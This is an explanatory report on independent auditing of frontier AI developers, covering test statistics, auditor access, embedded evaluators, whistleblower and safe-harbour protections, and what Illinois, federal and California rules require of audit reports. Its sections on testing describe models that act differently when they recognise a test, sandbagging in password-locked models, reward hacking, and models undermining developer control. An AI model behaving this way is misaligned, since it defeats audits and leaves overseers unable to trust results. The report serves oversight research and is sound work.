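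The chief executives of several frontier companies had by then committed to hosting evaluators with access similar to an employee's. That access could supply much of the evidence for AAL-2 and some of it for AAL-3. But AAL-3 also requires someone other than the auditee to pay, so an audit paid for by the developer could not reach it, regardless of the auditor's access.

A higher level is not worth its cost for every audit, and even AAL-4 would not make up for weak criteria.

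### What do 300 clean tests prove?

An auditor's confidence often depends on a limited number of tests. Suppose an auditor sends a medical chatbot 300 questions, chosen at random from those that patients ask, and gets no dangerous answers. If the chatbot's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 safe answers is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The auditor can work out the failure rate at which this chance would be only 5%:

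(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A chatbot with a failure rate above about 1% would get through this many trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same upper limit.

A chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to one in every 200 questions would still have a 22% chance of passing all 300 trials. At a rate just under 1%, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day would give nearly 10,000 dangerous answers daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

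The calculation also fails if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the auditor wrote 30 questions and reworded each of them ten times. If the chatbot tends to get every version of a question right or every version wrong, the auditor effectively has closer to 30 trials than 300, and the upper limit rises to about 9.5%.

A larger error arises when the trials do not resemble real use. Suppose all 300 questions are in English, but 10% of patients write in Spanish, and the chatbot gives dangerous answers to 20% of those patients. Even if it never fails in English, its overall failure rate is 2%, twice the auditor's upper limit. Testing more English questions would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong failure rate. Brundage and colleagues recommend using test inputs that represent real use and checking that the test version has the same settings as the version on sale.

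An average failure rate is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter fails 0.5% of the time, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has a 92% chance of getting past it at least once. A skilled attacker will do better by learning from each blocked attempt. Auditors therefore need to test safeguards against determined attackers as well as ordinary users.

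#### Models that behave differently when tested

The 1% limit also assumes that a model behaves the same for an auditor as for anyone else. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported on an experiment in which researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that the models answered apparent employees of AI labs more cautiously and reasoned at greater length. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer models no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

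A small average effect would hardly matter to an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot fails 1% or 10% of the time, but it could matter a great deal for rare failures. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 270 of 300 trials. Only the other 30 trials test its ordinary behaviour, and there is a 21% chance that none of them produces a failure. The auditor would then report an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, when the true rate in real use is 5%. If the model recognised every trial, running more of them would not help.

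Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling everyday interactions doesn't reveal new problems before they happen.

Both have a point. Samples of real use are probably the best way to measure common errors, provided that the auditor can protect users' privacy. But catastrophes are too rare to show up in a sample. To assess the danger before one happens, an auditor has to combine indirect evidence about what the model can do with its safeguards off, how well the safeguards resist attack, and whether the company would notice a problem. No formula turns those findings into a probability of disaster, so an adequacy assessment will depend heavily on judgement even when each test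 is statistically sound.

Some precautions make the tests more reliable. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their questions and pass marks before they see any results, so they can't adjust the standard afterwards. Companies should also agree not to train models on the auditor's questions. An auditor with access to a model's inner workings can look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, although this is still difficult.

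### How long does a conclusion last?

Timing matters more for adequacy assessments than for compliance audits. Developers change their models, filters and tools so often that an assessment that a model is safe may be out of date within days, whereas a finding that a developer followed its framework in 2028 will still be true in 2030.

The Illinois audit is yearly. If an auditor finishes in January and the developer releases a new model in February, the auditor might not examine that model until the following January, after customers have used it for 11 months. At release, the developer must publish a summary of its own risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, which could be not at all.

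Under the FRONTIER Act, each IVO would decide how often to report, but it would have to do so at least once every six months. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a substantial modification, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works). If an IVO concluded that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell the government and the developer. But the seven days would start when the IVO reached that conclusion, not when the developer changed the model, so the rule would be of little use unless the IVO was monitoring the model closely. The bill doesn't require a new assessment before each release.

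GovAI recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, prefers to let developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should assess, based on what is most likely to produce meaningful results. This flexibility has a sound technical reason, since tests of a half-trained model may reveal little about the final one. But a developer that controls the timing can invite assessors so late that nobody could act on their findings before release.

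Different parts of a company change at different speeds, so Brundage and colleagues propose several schedules at once:

- Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year.
- A release, a major training run or a serious incident would prompt a separate review.
- Automated tools would monitor a deployed system's behaviour and settings continuously.

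They would also attach conditions to each conclusion, such as the model version and the safety settings, and withdraw or downgrade it when a condition no longer held. This is less misleading than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which can remain valid after the model behind the product has been replaced. Deciding which changes count is difficult. A new tool or a looser filter can make a system more dangerous even if the underlying model stays the same, and experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. If every change did, a developer that updated its system weekly would need 52 reviews a year, and auditors would have to rush them. One compromise would be to repeat a fixed set of tests after every update and begin a full review if the results changed noticeably or the update added a kind of capability that the tests didn't cover.

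### Catastrophes or everyday harms?

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act focus on catastrophic risk, which they define by the harm from a single incident. If a chatbot encouraged 200 people to harm themselves, each in a separate conversation, that would not be a catastrophe under either text, because no single incident would harm more than 50 people and encouraging self-harm is not among the kinds of conduct they list. An auditor could correctly report that the developer had fully complied.

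CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, which sets out eight conditions for effective assessment, warns about this kind of gap. It argues that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important ways harm arises, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Brundage and colleagues also favour a broader scope than the laws set. Their proposed audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm.

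The main argument for a narrow scope is that there are too few auditors. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, so each additional subject makes an audit harder to staff. Two other arguments are that catastrophes may be irreversible and that laws against discrimination and fraud already cover many everyday harms. OpenAI's blueprint says rules for frontier AI should focus on the gravest risks to avoid burdening start-ups unnecessarily.

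Khan finds this focus defensible and, in principle, easier to administer, but also convenient for developers. It leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and consumer harm, which drive most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on companies that sell products. Two of the four dangers in the blueprint, loss of human control and AI that speeds up its own development, also have no accepted measure. Under a narrow scope, many of the scarce auditors would therefore work in the areas where their tests are weakest. That may still be right if those dangers are the largest, but it would be a reason to spend more on developing the tests.

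The shortage of experts is a limited argument against auditing everyday systems, because that work and testing models for dangerous capabilities mostly need different people. A statistician who calculates impact ratios for hiring tools would not otherwise be assessing a model's knowledge of viruses. Competition for specialists is more serious within a frontier developer, where the same few people might have to test safeguards against both cyberattacks and self-harm.

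The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) suggests a way to share this work. Its more than 100 signatories want each frontier company to host several evaluation organisations with expertise in different risks, and want them to examine significant incidents of real-world harm as well as the models. Incidents are a relatively easy place to start because a company should already have records of complaints about self-harm or fraud, and an auditor doesn't need to invent a new test to check whether staff investigated them.

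A law can cover everyday harms and still not produce useful audits. CDT thinks the scope of New York City's rule on hiring tools, for example, was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

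## What access must auditors get?

Sensible criteria are of little use if the developer decides what the auditor sees. If a company supplied only a chat window, a folder of slides and an hour with its policy team, even a skilled auditor would miss most serious failures.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares the kinds of access an auditor can have. Auditors with "black-box" access can only send queries and read the answers. "White-box" access lets them study the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access lets them see how the company built the model and uses it. Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors limited to queries miss a great deal, and that readers need to know what access an auditor had to interpret the audit.

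### What each kind of access can reveal

| Access | What the auditor can do | What it can reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Ask questions and read the answers | Common errors, biased answers, weak filters | Rare failures, concealed abilities, the causes of a fault |
| Internal model information | Read the model's written reasoning and measure activity inside it | Signs that the model recognised a test or hid its reasons | Abilities the model did not use during the test |
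| Weights and fine-tuning | Calculate effective attacks; retrain a copy of the model | Suppressed abilities; safeguards that a little retraining removes | What the company does with the model |
| Documents, logs and staff | Compare what the company did with what it promised | Skipped tests, overridden results, undisclosed systems | Faults that nobody in the company noticed or recorded |

Access to the weights makes the search for attacks much faster. Suppose a prompt is 20 tokens (word fragments) long and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are about a million ways to change one token, and an auditor with only a chat window would have to try them one by one. With the weights, the auditor can use a single calculation to roughly rank all million changes by how much each would raise the chance of a forbidden answer, then test the few hundred most promising.

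Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can expose an ability that a model does not otherwise show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of the task often restored the ability without the password. An auditor who could only query the models might have reported that they could not do the task. However, the researchers built these models to hide an ability, and a model that learned to underperform by itself might be harder to unlock.

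In the exercise where four teams looked for a model's hidden objective, only the team without the weights and training data failed. This supports the same conclusion, but one team is too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill.

Auditors sometimes need information that model weights don't contain. A complete list of applicants would have helped the auditor of the CV-screening tool, but the weights would not, because the filter that rejected so many women was outside the model. Documents and staff are also the main sources of evidence for any compliance audit. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, the company gave it existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. The existing documents were probably the hardest to tailor to the review, since they had been written for other purposes.

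Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught that year's attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company long before release, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which no test of the model alone can measure. Apollo wants to do evaluations inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this argument, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

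### What the law and the bill promise

The Illinois law is narrower on access than the federal bill. The table compares the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, as enacted, with the two access clauses in the U.S. House of Representatives bill.

| | Illinois yearly audit | FRONTIER Act yearly audit | FRONTIER Act assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor may see | All "materials" reasonably necessary | Materials, records, personnel, systems and other necessary information | The same as for the federal yearly audit |
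| Speed | Not mentioned | Timely | Timely, on request |
| Grounds for security rules | Trade secrets and business information, cybersecurity, national security, public safety | The same as in Illinois | Trade secrets and business information |
| Limits on those rules | None in the clause | None in the clause | Must be reasonable and narrowly tailored |
| Limits on access in the report | Not among the required contents | Not among the required contents | Must be described if material |

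An Illinois auditor can demand unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes under the Act. A developer could plausibly refuse to make an engineer available for an interview, because an interview is harder to describe as a "material". The auditor's best reply is that the Act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which they can't do without interviews. If the developer still refused, the auditor could decline to sign the report.

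The penalties differ too. Under the federal bill, a very large developer that denied an IVO the required access could pay up to $1 million a day. The Illinois Act lists failing to have an audit performed as an offence but doesn't specifically mention obstructing one. The attorney general could reasonably argue that an audit done without the necessary evidence isn't the audit the Act requires, but this argument is untested.

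### When does a security rule become an obstacle?

Developers have good reason to protect what auditors see. Stolen weights can't be recalled, and the results of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

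Both the Illinois law and the federal audit clause let developers restrict note-taking and copying, require auditors to work on company premises, and impose confidentiality. Whether such a restriction is reasonable depends on what it stops the auditor from finding out.

- Work on site. This usually costs only time and travel. Casper and colleagues suggested secure sites as a way to give auditors deep access without letting the weights leave the company. It becomes an obstacle if the auditor can't use its own testing software there.
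- A ban on notes. An auditor checking 25 promised steps for each of 40 releases has 1,000 entries to compare with the company's logs, and nobody can do that from memory. The company could let the auditor keep notes on a secure machine on site, provided that company staff can't read them and learn what the auditor suspects.
- A ban on keeping evidence. Without copies, a second team can't repeat the work and the auditor can't defend its conclusion later. The federal bill would make IVOs keep their supporting materials for five years, so a total ban would clash with that duty. Illinois requires the developer to keep the full report but doesn't require the auditor to keep anything.
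- Slow approval. If a company takes two weeks to answer each request, an auditor in a 12-week audit can follow a trail through only six rounds of questions.

The IVO clause is stricter with developers than the others, but it may be too narrow because it mentions only trade secrets and confidential business information. A developer that wanted to stop an IVO from copying a dangerous biological protocol would have to argue that the protocol was a business secret, even though the real reason was public safety. Congress could add public safety and cybersecurity to the list and keep the requirement that each rule be narrowly tailored.

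#### What a duty to report limits adds

If auditors must disclose each important refusal, a company that refuses access will face more suspicion. Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers are hiding a serious breach, and 90% of them refuse to hand over certain logs. Of the 900 honest developers, 20% refuse the same logs for genuine security reasons. That makes 90 dishonest and 180 honest refusals, so a reader who learns that a developer refused should raise the estimated chance of a breach from 10% to 90 ÷ 270, or about 33%. If the report looks clean because it omits the refusal, the reader has no reason to raise the estimate.

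Honest developers would also have a reason to find a safe way to share the logs, since refusing would make them look worse. But the duty covers only the limits an auditor knows about. If no one mentions an internal model, the auditor can't report that the company withheld it. This is one reason access to staff matters so much.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

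#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work under the new arrangement. The stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems and the company's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, company equipment and a workspace. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that team members can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic is also working with the biological-risk nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

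The first published results came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Outsiders could hardly have studied that question using only the chat interface. But much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. Deep access can leave an evaluator as uncertain as the company, but it at least lets the public learn that the company is uncertain.

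#### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would assess its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI set the scope of each project with the assessor.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it.

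Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower project that lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited written reasoning, selected tests and many records of past runs. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access, and that it and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027.

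Researchers outside the programme were more critical. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

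Both the criticism and the reply are fair. A six-week pilot is a sensible way to discover problems such as secure computers that can't run an assessor's software. But the company chose which models and tests the assessors would see, so the pilot was poorly suited to finding problems the company would prefer to hide.

#### What happens if a company withdraws access?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. A bank that expels its supervisors has to answer to the government. In September, before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and that METR had too few staff to check a company of that size.

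Public disclosure is the main safeguard when OpenAI refuses an auditor access. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If OpenAI refuses, Transluce can take the dispute to the company's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

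These rights would make it difficult for a company to withdraw access quietly, but they would not restore the access. An evaluator that wants to be invited back next year also has a reason to describe a refusal gently. A statutory right is stronger because a court can order the company to comply, and the federal bill would make an IVO's access enforceable in this way.

### Can staff speak freely to evaluators?

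Employees can tell an evaluator which log to ask for. Von Arx said that in interviews, employees "tell you what you're missing". But employees who could lose their jobs for saying too much have a reason to withhold information.

Suppose a safety researcher tells an outside evaluator that their company skipped a promised test, and the company fires the researcher for mishandling confidential information. The company says it objected only to how the researcher shared the information, but the researcher says that talking to the evaluator was part of the job.

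The researcher and the company could both be telling the truth, since someone can share information in good faith and still break a rule about how to share it. Without the policy and the messages, outsiders couldn't tell whether the rule was clear, or whether the company would have dismissed someone for the same breach in a conversation with a supplier. Even if the company was right, other employees might decide it is safer to say little to evaluators.

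Under OpenAI's November programme, Apollo's staff can speak with employees whom the company has pre-approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally.

Approval protects the employees on the list, who know they are allowed to talk. But it exposes an engineer who isn't on the list and saw a manager override a failed test, because the assessor would have to alert the company before hearing the details. A better rule would let any employee speak to an assessor in confidence about safety, and would restrict what they share only for narrow categories of secrets, such as the methods used to train a model.

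Illinois law does not close this gap. From 2027 it will bar frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if they report to state officials, federal authorities or people inside the company with the relevant authority, a list that excludes the auditor. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, as the Illinois General Assembly defines them, although the state's general whistleblower law still protects others who report violations.

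Legislators could fix this by adding the auditor to the list of recipients and protecting ordinary answers to an auditor's questions. Until they do, an auditor could ask to see the anonymous internal reports that large developers must let these employees make, and check how managers responded. Those records seem to be "materials" that an auditor needs to assess internal controls.

### Auditors whom nobody invited

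Academics, journalists and campaigners can't read a company's internal logs, but no company approves their staff or chooses their questions. For example, a university group can decide on its own to study how a chatbot treats Spanish speakers, which a company might never ask an invited evaluator to do.

Independent research on a company's systems often breaks its terms of service. Those terms commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, but a researcher has to try to bypass them to find out whether they work. The company can then close the researcher's account and end the study. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy.

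Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue over good-faith safety research that followed agreed rules for disclosing problems. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Independent bodies such as universities could decide who qualifies, or researchers could appeal suspensions to an independent reviewer, to keep developers from favouring friendly researchers.

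Some people with bad intentions would call themselves researchers, and an automated filter can hardly distinguish a researcher who asks a model for help with a nerve agent from someone who wants to make one. Advance registration would mostly solve this problem, because the developer could compare the queries with the registered plan. But it would hinder journalists who need to test a product quickly or secretly, so they would have to rely on the appeal.

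Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They recommended standard forms for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a way to send one report to every developer it may affect. Sharing reports this way would be useful because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

#### How much does the law protect them now?

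The main anti-hacking statute in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. Courts have reduced the legal risk for researchers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers planned to use fake accounts to test hiring sites for discrimination, and a federal district court held that breaking a website's terms of service was not by itself a crime under the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to obtain information don't exceed their access by using it for a forbidden purpose. The Court left open whether a contract alone can set the limits of access.

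Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy concerns security flaws, so it is unclear whether it covers a study of racial bias or bad medical advice. The department can change the policy at any time, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing for breach of contract.

Auditors also risk violating copyright law, which forbids people to bypass technical controls on access to software. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress, who grants exemptions from this ban, declined to create one for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI, though an existing exemption for security research remained. The next set of exemptions is due in 2027.

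The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers the right to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. This right doesn't extend to AI developers in general.

The Illinois law and the federal bill both provide a channel for the public, including researchers, to report critical safety incidents. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. Neither the law nor the bill counts a biased or misleading chatbot as a critical safety incident unless the harm is catastrophic, so most of what uninvited auditors find would not qualify.

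## What must an audit report say, and who may read it?

Uninvited researchers can publish what they find, but when an auditor has inside access, a law or contract determines what goes into the report, who receives it and what the company may redact.

### The parts of a usable report

The people who rely on a report did not watch the audit, so they need enough detail to know what the conclusion covers and how far to trust it.

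- Scope. The systems and risks that the auditor examined, and the important ones it left out.
- Period. A finding about January to June is no evidence about a model released in July.
- Criteria. The law or framework that the auditor applied, and which version, since a developer can revise its framework during the year.
- Evidence. "We reviewed the release process" could mean that the auditor read a two-page policy or that it checked the records of 40 releases.
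- Limits on access. Each important request that the company refused, restricted or answered too late.
- Conflicts of interest. Payments, free use of models, old jobs and close relationships.
- Findings, graded by severity. Suppose an auditor finds 11 forms that staff filed late and one safeguard that nobody tested. The company could truthfully announce "12 deviations, mostly administrative", and readers would miss the one that matters.
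- Conclusion. A direct answer to the audit's question, with the level of assurance behind it.
- Signature. A named person whose reputation will suffer if the report is wrong.

Scope is probably the easiest part to leave out without writing anything false. Imagine a developer called Alder that sells a chatbot and a coding agent, and uses a more capable model internally. An auditor spends ten weeks on the chatbot's safeguards against biological misuse, and could write either of these reports:

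> Report A. We audited Alder's safeguards against its published safety framework. We found no material deviations.

> Report B. We audited the safeguards against biological misuse in Alder's chatbot from 10 January to 20 March 2028. We did not examine the coding agent, Alder's internal model or any safeguards against cyberattacks. Within this scope, we found no material deviations from Alder's published safety framework.

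Both reports describe the same work. A bank thinking of buying the coding agent would find Report A reassuring, but would learn from Report B that the auditor never looked at the product. Alder could still quote only the last few words of Report B in an advertisement. A careful auditor would therefore put the scope and the conclusion in the same sentence to make it harder to quote one without the other.

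### What the laws require

The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit copies the Illinois list of contents almost exactly, so the two share a column here.

| Part | Illinois audit and FRONTIER Act yearly audit | FRONTIER Act report by an IVO | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Not listed | Required | Required |
| Period | Not listed | Required | Not listed |
| Evidence | Method and nature of the information reviewed | Materials reviewed and methods | Documents needed to show the basis of the results |
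| Limits on access | Not listed | Required | Required, along with anything in scope that the auditor did not assess |
| Conflicts | Any conflicts among the audit's staff, and how the auditor manages them | Signatory certifies that there are none | Not listed |
| Findings | Material deviations and the reasons for them | Failures, deficiencies and material weaknesses | Deficiencies |
| Signature | Lead auditor certifies the results | Lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material | Auditor states that the audit followed the law |

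In Illinois, an auditor could issue a report close to Report A. The report would also have to describe the auditor's method and the nature of the information reviewed. An attentive reader might work out the scope from these, but the statute doesn't require auditors to state plainly what they left out. An auditor who wanted to say so could cite the Act's requirement to follow generally accepted auditing standards. An IVO that signed Report A would probably be certifying something false, because the missing scope is material.

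None of the texts requires auditors to grade their findings by severity. The federal bill comes closest with the phrase "failure, deficiency, or material weakness". US accountants use "material weakness" for the most serious kind of fault in a company's controls. The bill does not define the term, however, so two IVOs could use it for faults that differ greatly in severity.

### Who receives the report?

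| Audit | Who gets the full report | What the public gets | Who must keep it, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The developer | A summary and a redacted copy within 30 days | The developer, for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer, and the Under Secretary if the developer redacts anything | The same as in Illinois | The same as in Illinois |
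| FRONTIER Act, IVO report | The developer and the Under Secretary at the same time; the US Attorney General on request | The same as in Illinois | The developer and the IVO, for at least five years, with supporting materials |
| California AB 1405 | The auditee | Nothing | The auditor, for at least ten years, with supporting documents |

A developer that sees the report first may be able to delay it or influence its wording. In Illinois the 30 days start when the developer receives "the audit report", and the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish it. A developer could receive a draft and dispute the wording of a finding for two months, and the 30 days would start only when it accepted a final version. Simultaneous submission prevents a developer from delaying a finished IVO report, but the bill doesn't forbid IVOs to share drafts. It shouldn't, because the developer may spot factual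 errors or a dangerous technical detail. The regulations could require IVOs to keep each draft and the developer's comments so that the Under Secretary could see what changed.

AB 1405 has one of the better lists of what a report must contain, but it guarantees access only to the auditee. The auditor gives the report to the auditee, and neither has to publish it or send it to the state, according to the enacted text on CalMatters. A company could advertise that a registered auditor had examined its controls and never release the list of deficiencies. Customers with enough bargaining power can insist on reading the report before they buy, but a job applicant can't. By contrast, large online platforms in the EU and employers in New York City already have to publish audit results.

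### Do Illinois officials see the full report?

Law firms have given different accounts of which version of the audit report Illinois officials receive. Cooley wrote that a developer must publish a redacted version and "provide the audit report" to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, which seems to mean the full report. Levi and colleagues wrote that officials receive the redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) wrote that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted copy.

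Under the statute enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, the developer must send officials "a copy of the redacted report". If they ask for access to the auditor's report, the developer may make the same redactions to it.

The bill's history supports this reading. Its sponsor filed two amendments eight days apart in May 2026, and the Senate adopted both on 21 May, according to LegiScan. The texts published by the Illinois General Assembly show that the earlier amendment would have given officials access on request "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law", while the later one let developers make their ordinary redactions instead. The Act contains the later wording.

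Some of the confusion may come from a clause in the Act that exempts from public records requests "any unredacted version" of an audit report that officials possess. The clause protects a full copy if officials have one, perhaps because a developer volunteered it or the attorney general obtained it in a lawsuit, but it doesn't entitle them to one.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the developer sends the Under Secretary and the Attorney General a redacted copy of the federal yearly audit report. A separate clause requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. Of the two officials, only the Under Secretary would therefore seem to get the unredacted report.

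### Who decides what to black out?

Under all three rules that require publication, the developer makes the redactions. Illinois allows only those necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction in the published copy, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information.

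Suppose the text under the heading "Deviation 3" in an Illinois report is blacked out, and the developer's note reads "trade secret: training method". The attorney general can't tell whether the redaction covers only the method or also a statement that staff skipped a safety test. A developer that publishes a non-compliant document faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, but the attorney general might have to start a case without knowing what was redacted.

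IVO reports have a better procedure for challenging redactions. The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to review the redaction and can read the original report. A developer that published an over-redacted report could be fined up to $1 million a day. A journalist or researcher who suspected a redaction was unjustified would have to persuade one of these officials to challenge it.

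The summary needs as much attention as the redactions, because far more people will read it. Neither Illinois nor the federal bill specifies who writes it, so the developer presumably can. Illinois forbids developers from making materially misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, which should cover a summary that turned Report B into Report A. The federal bill bans developers from making false statements in the reports they publish with new models and the reports they send to the Under Secretary after an IVO's assessment, but these bans don't cover the public summaries of audits. General laws against deceptive advertising might still apply.

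Retention rules affect whether anyone can check an audit years later. Read literally, the Illinois law requires a developer that sells frontier models until 2040 to keep its 2028 report until 2045. But it doesn't require anyone to keep the auditor's notes and test results for that long. A court in 2035 could read the auditor's conclusions but might be unable to find out how the auditor reached them.

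### When must an auditor alert the government?

Under the federal bill, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, rather than wait for a yearly report. It could also refer any violation of the bill's rules on assessments to the Attorney General.

An IVO must report within seven days that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, but the bill doesn't require developers to publish these supplemental reports as it does the regular ones. An IVO could approve a developer's safeguards in January and withdraw its approval in February, while the January report stayed on the developer's website. The next regular report might not be due until July, and the developer would then have another 30 days to publish it. Congress could fix this by requiring a notice on the original report within a day or two of the withdrawal, even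 if the reasons had to stay confidential for longer.

The Illinois Act does not require auditors to alert the state. They could use the public channel for reporting critical safety incidents, but the developer may have bound them to confidentiality, and the Act makes no exception for such reports. The Act also defines these incidents narrowly. If an auditor discovered that intruders had copied a model's weights, this would not count as unauthorised access under the Act unless it had led to death or injury.

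Illinois also does not require anyone to explain why an audit ended early. When a US public company's auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must disclose the change and certain disagreements with the auditor. A similar rule for AI audits would make it harder for a developer to replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one before the report was finished.

### What the voluntary agreements allow

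Today, evaluators who work inside AI companies publish under contracts. Anthropic says it can't share all the information that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions.

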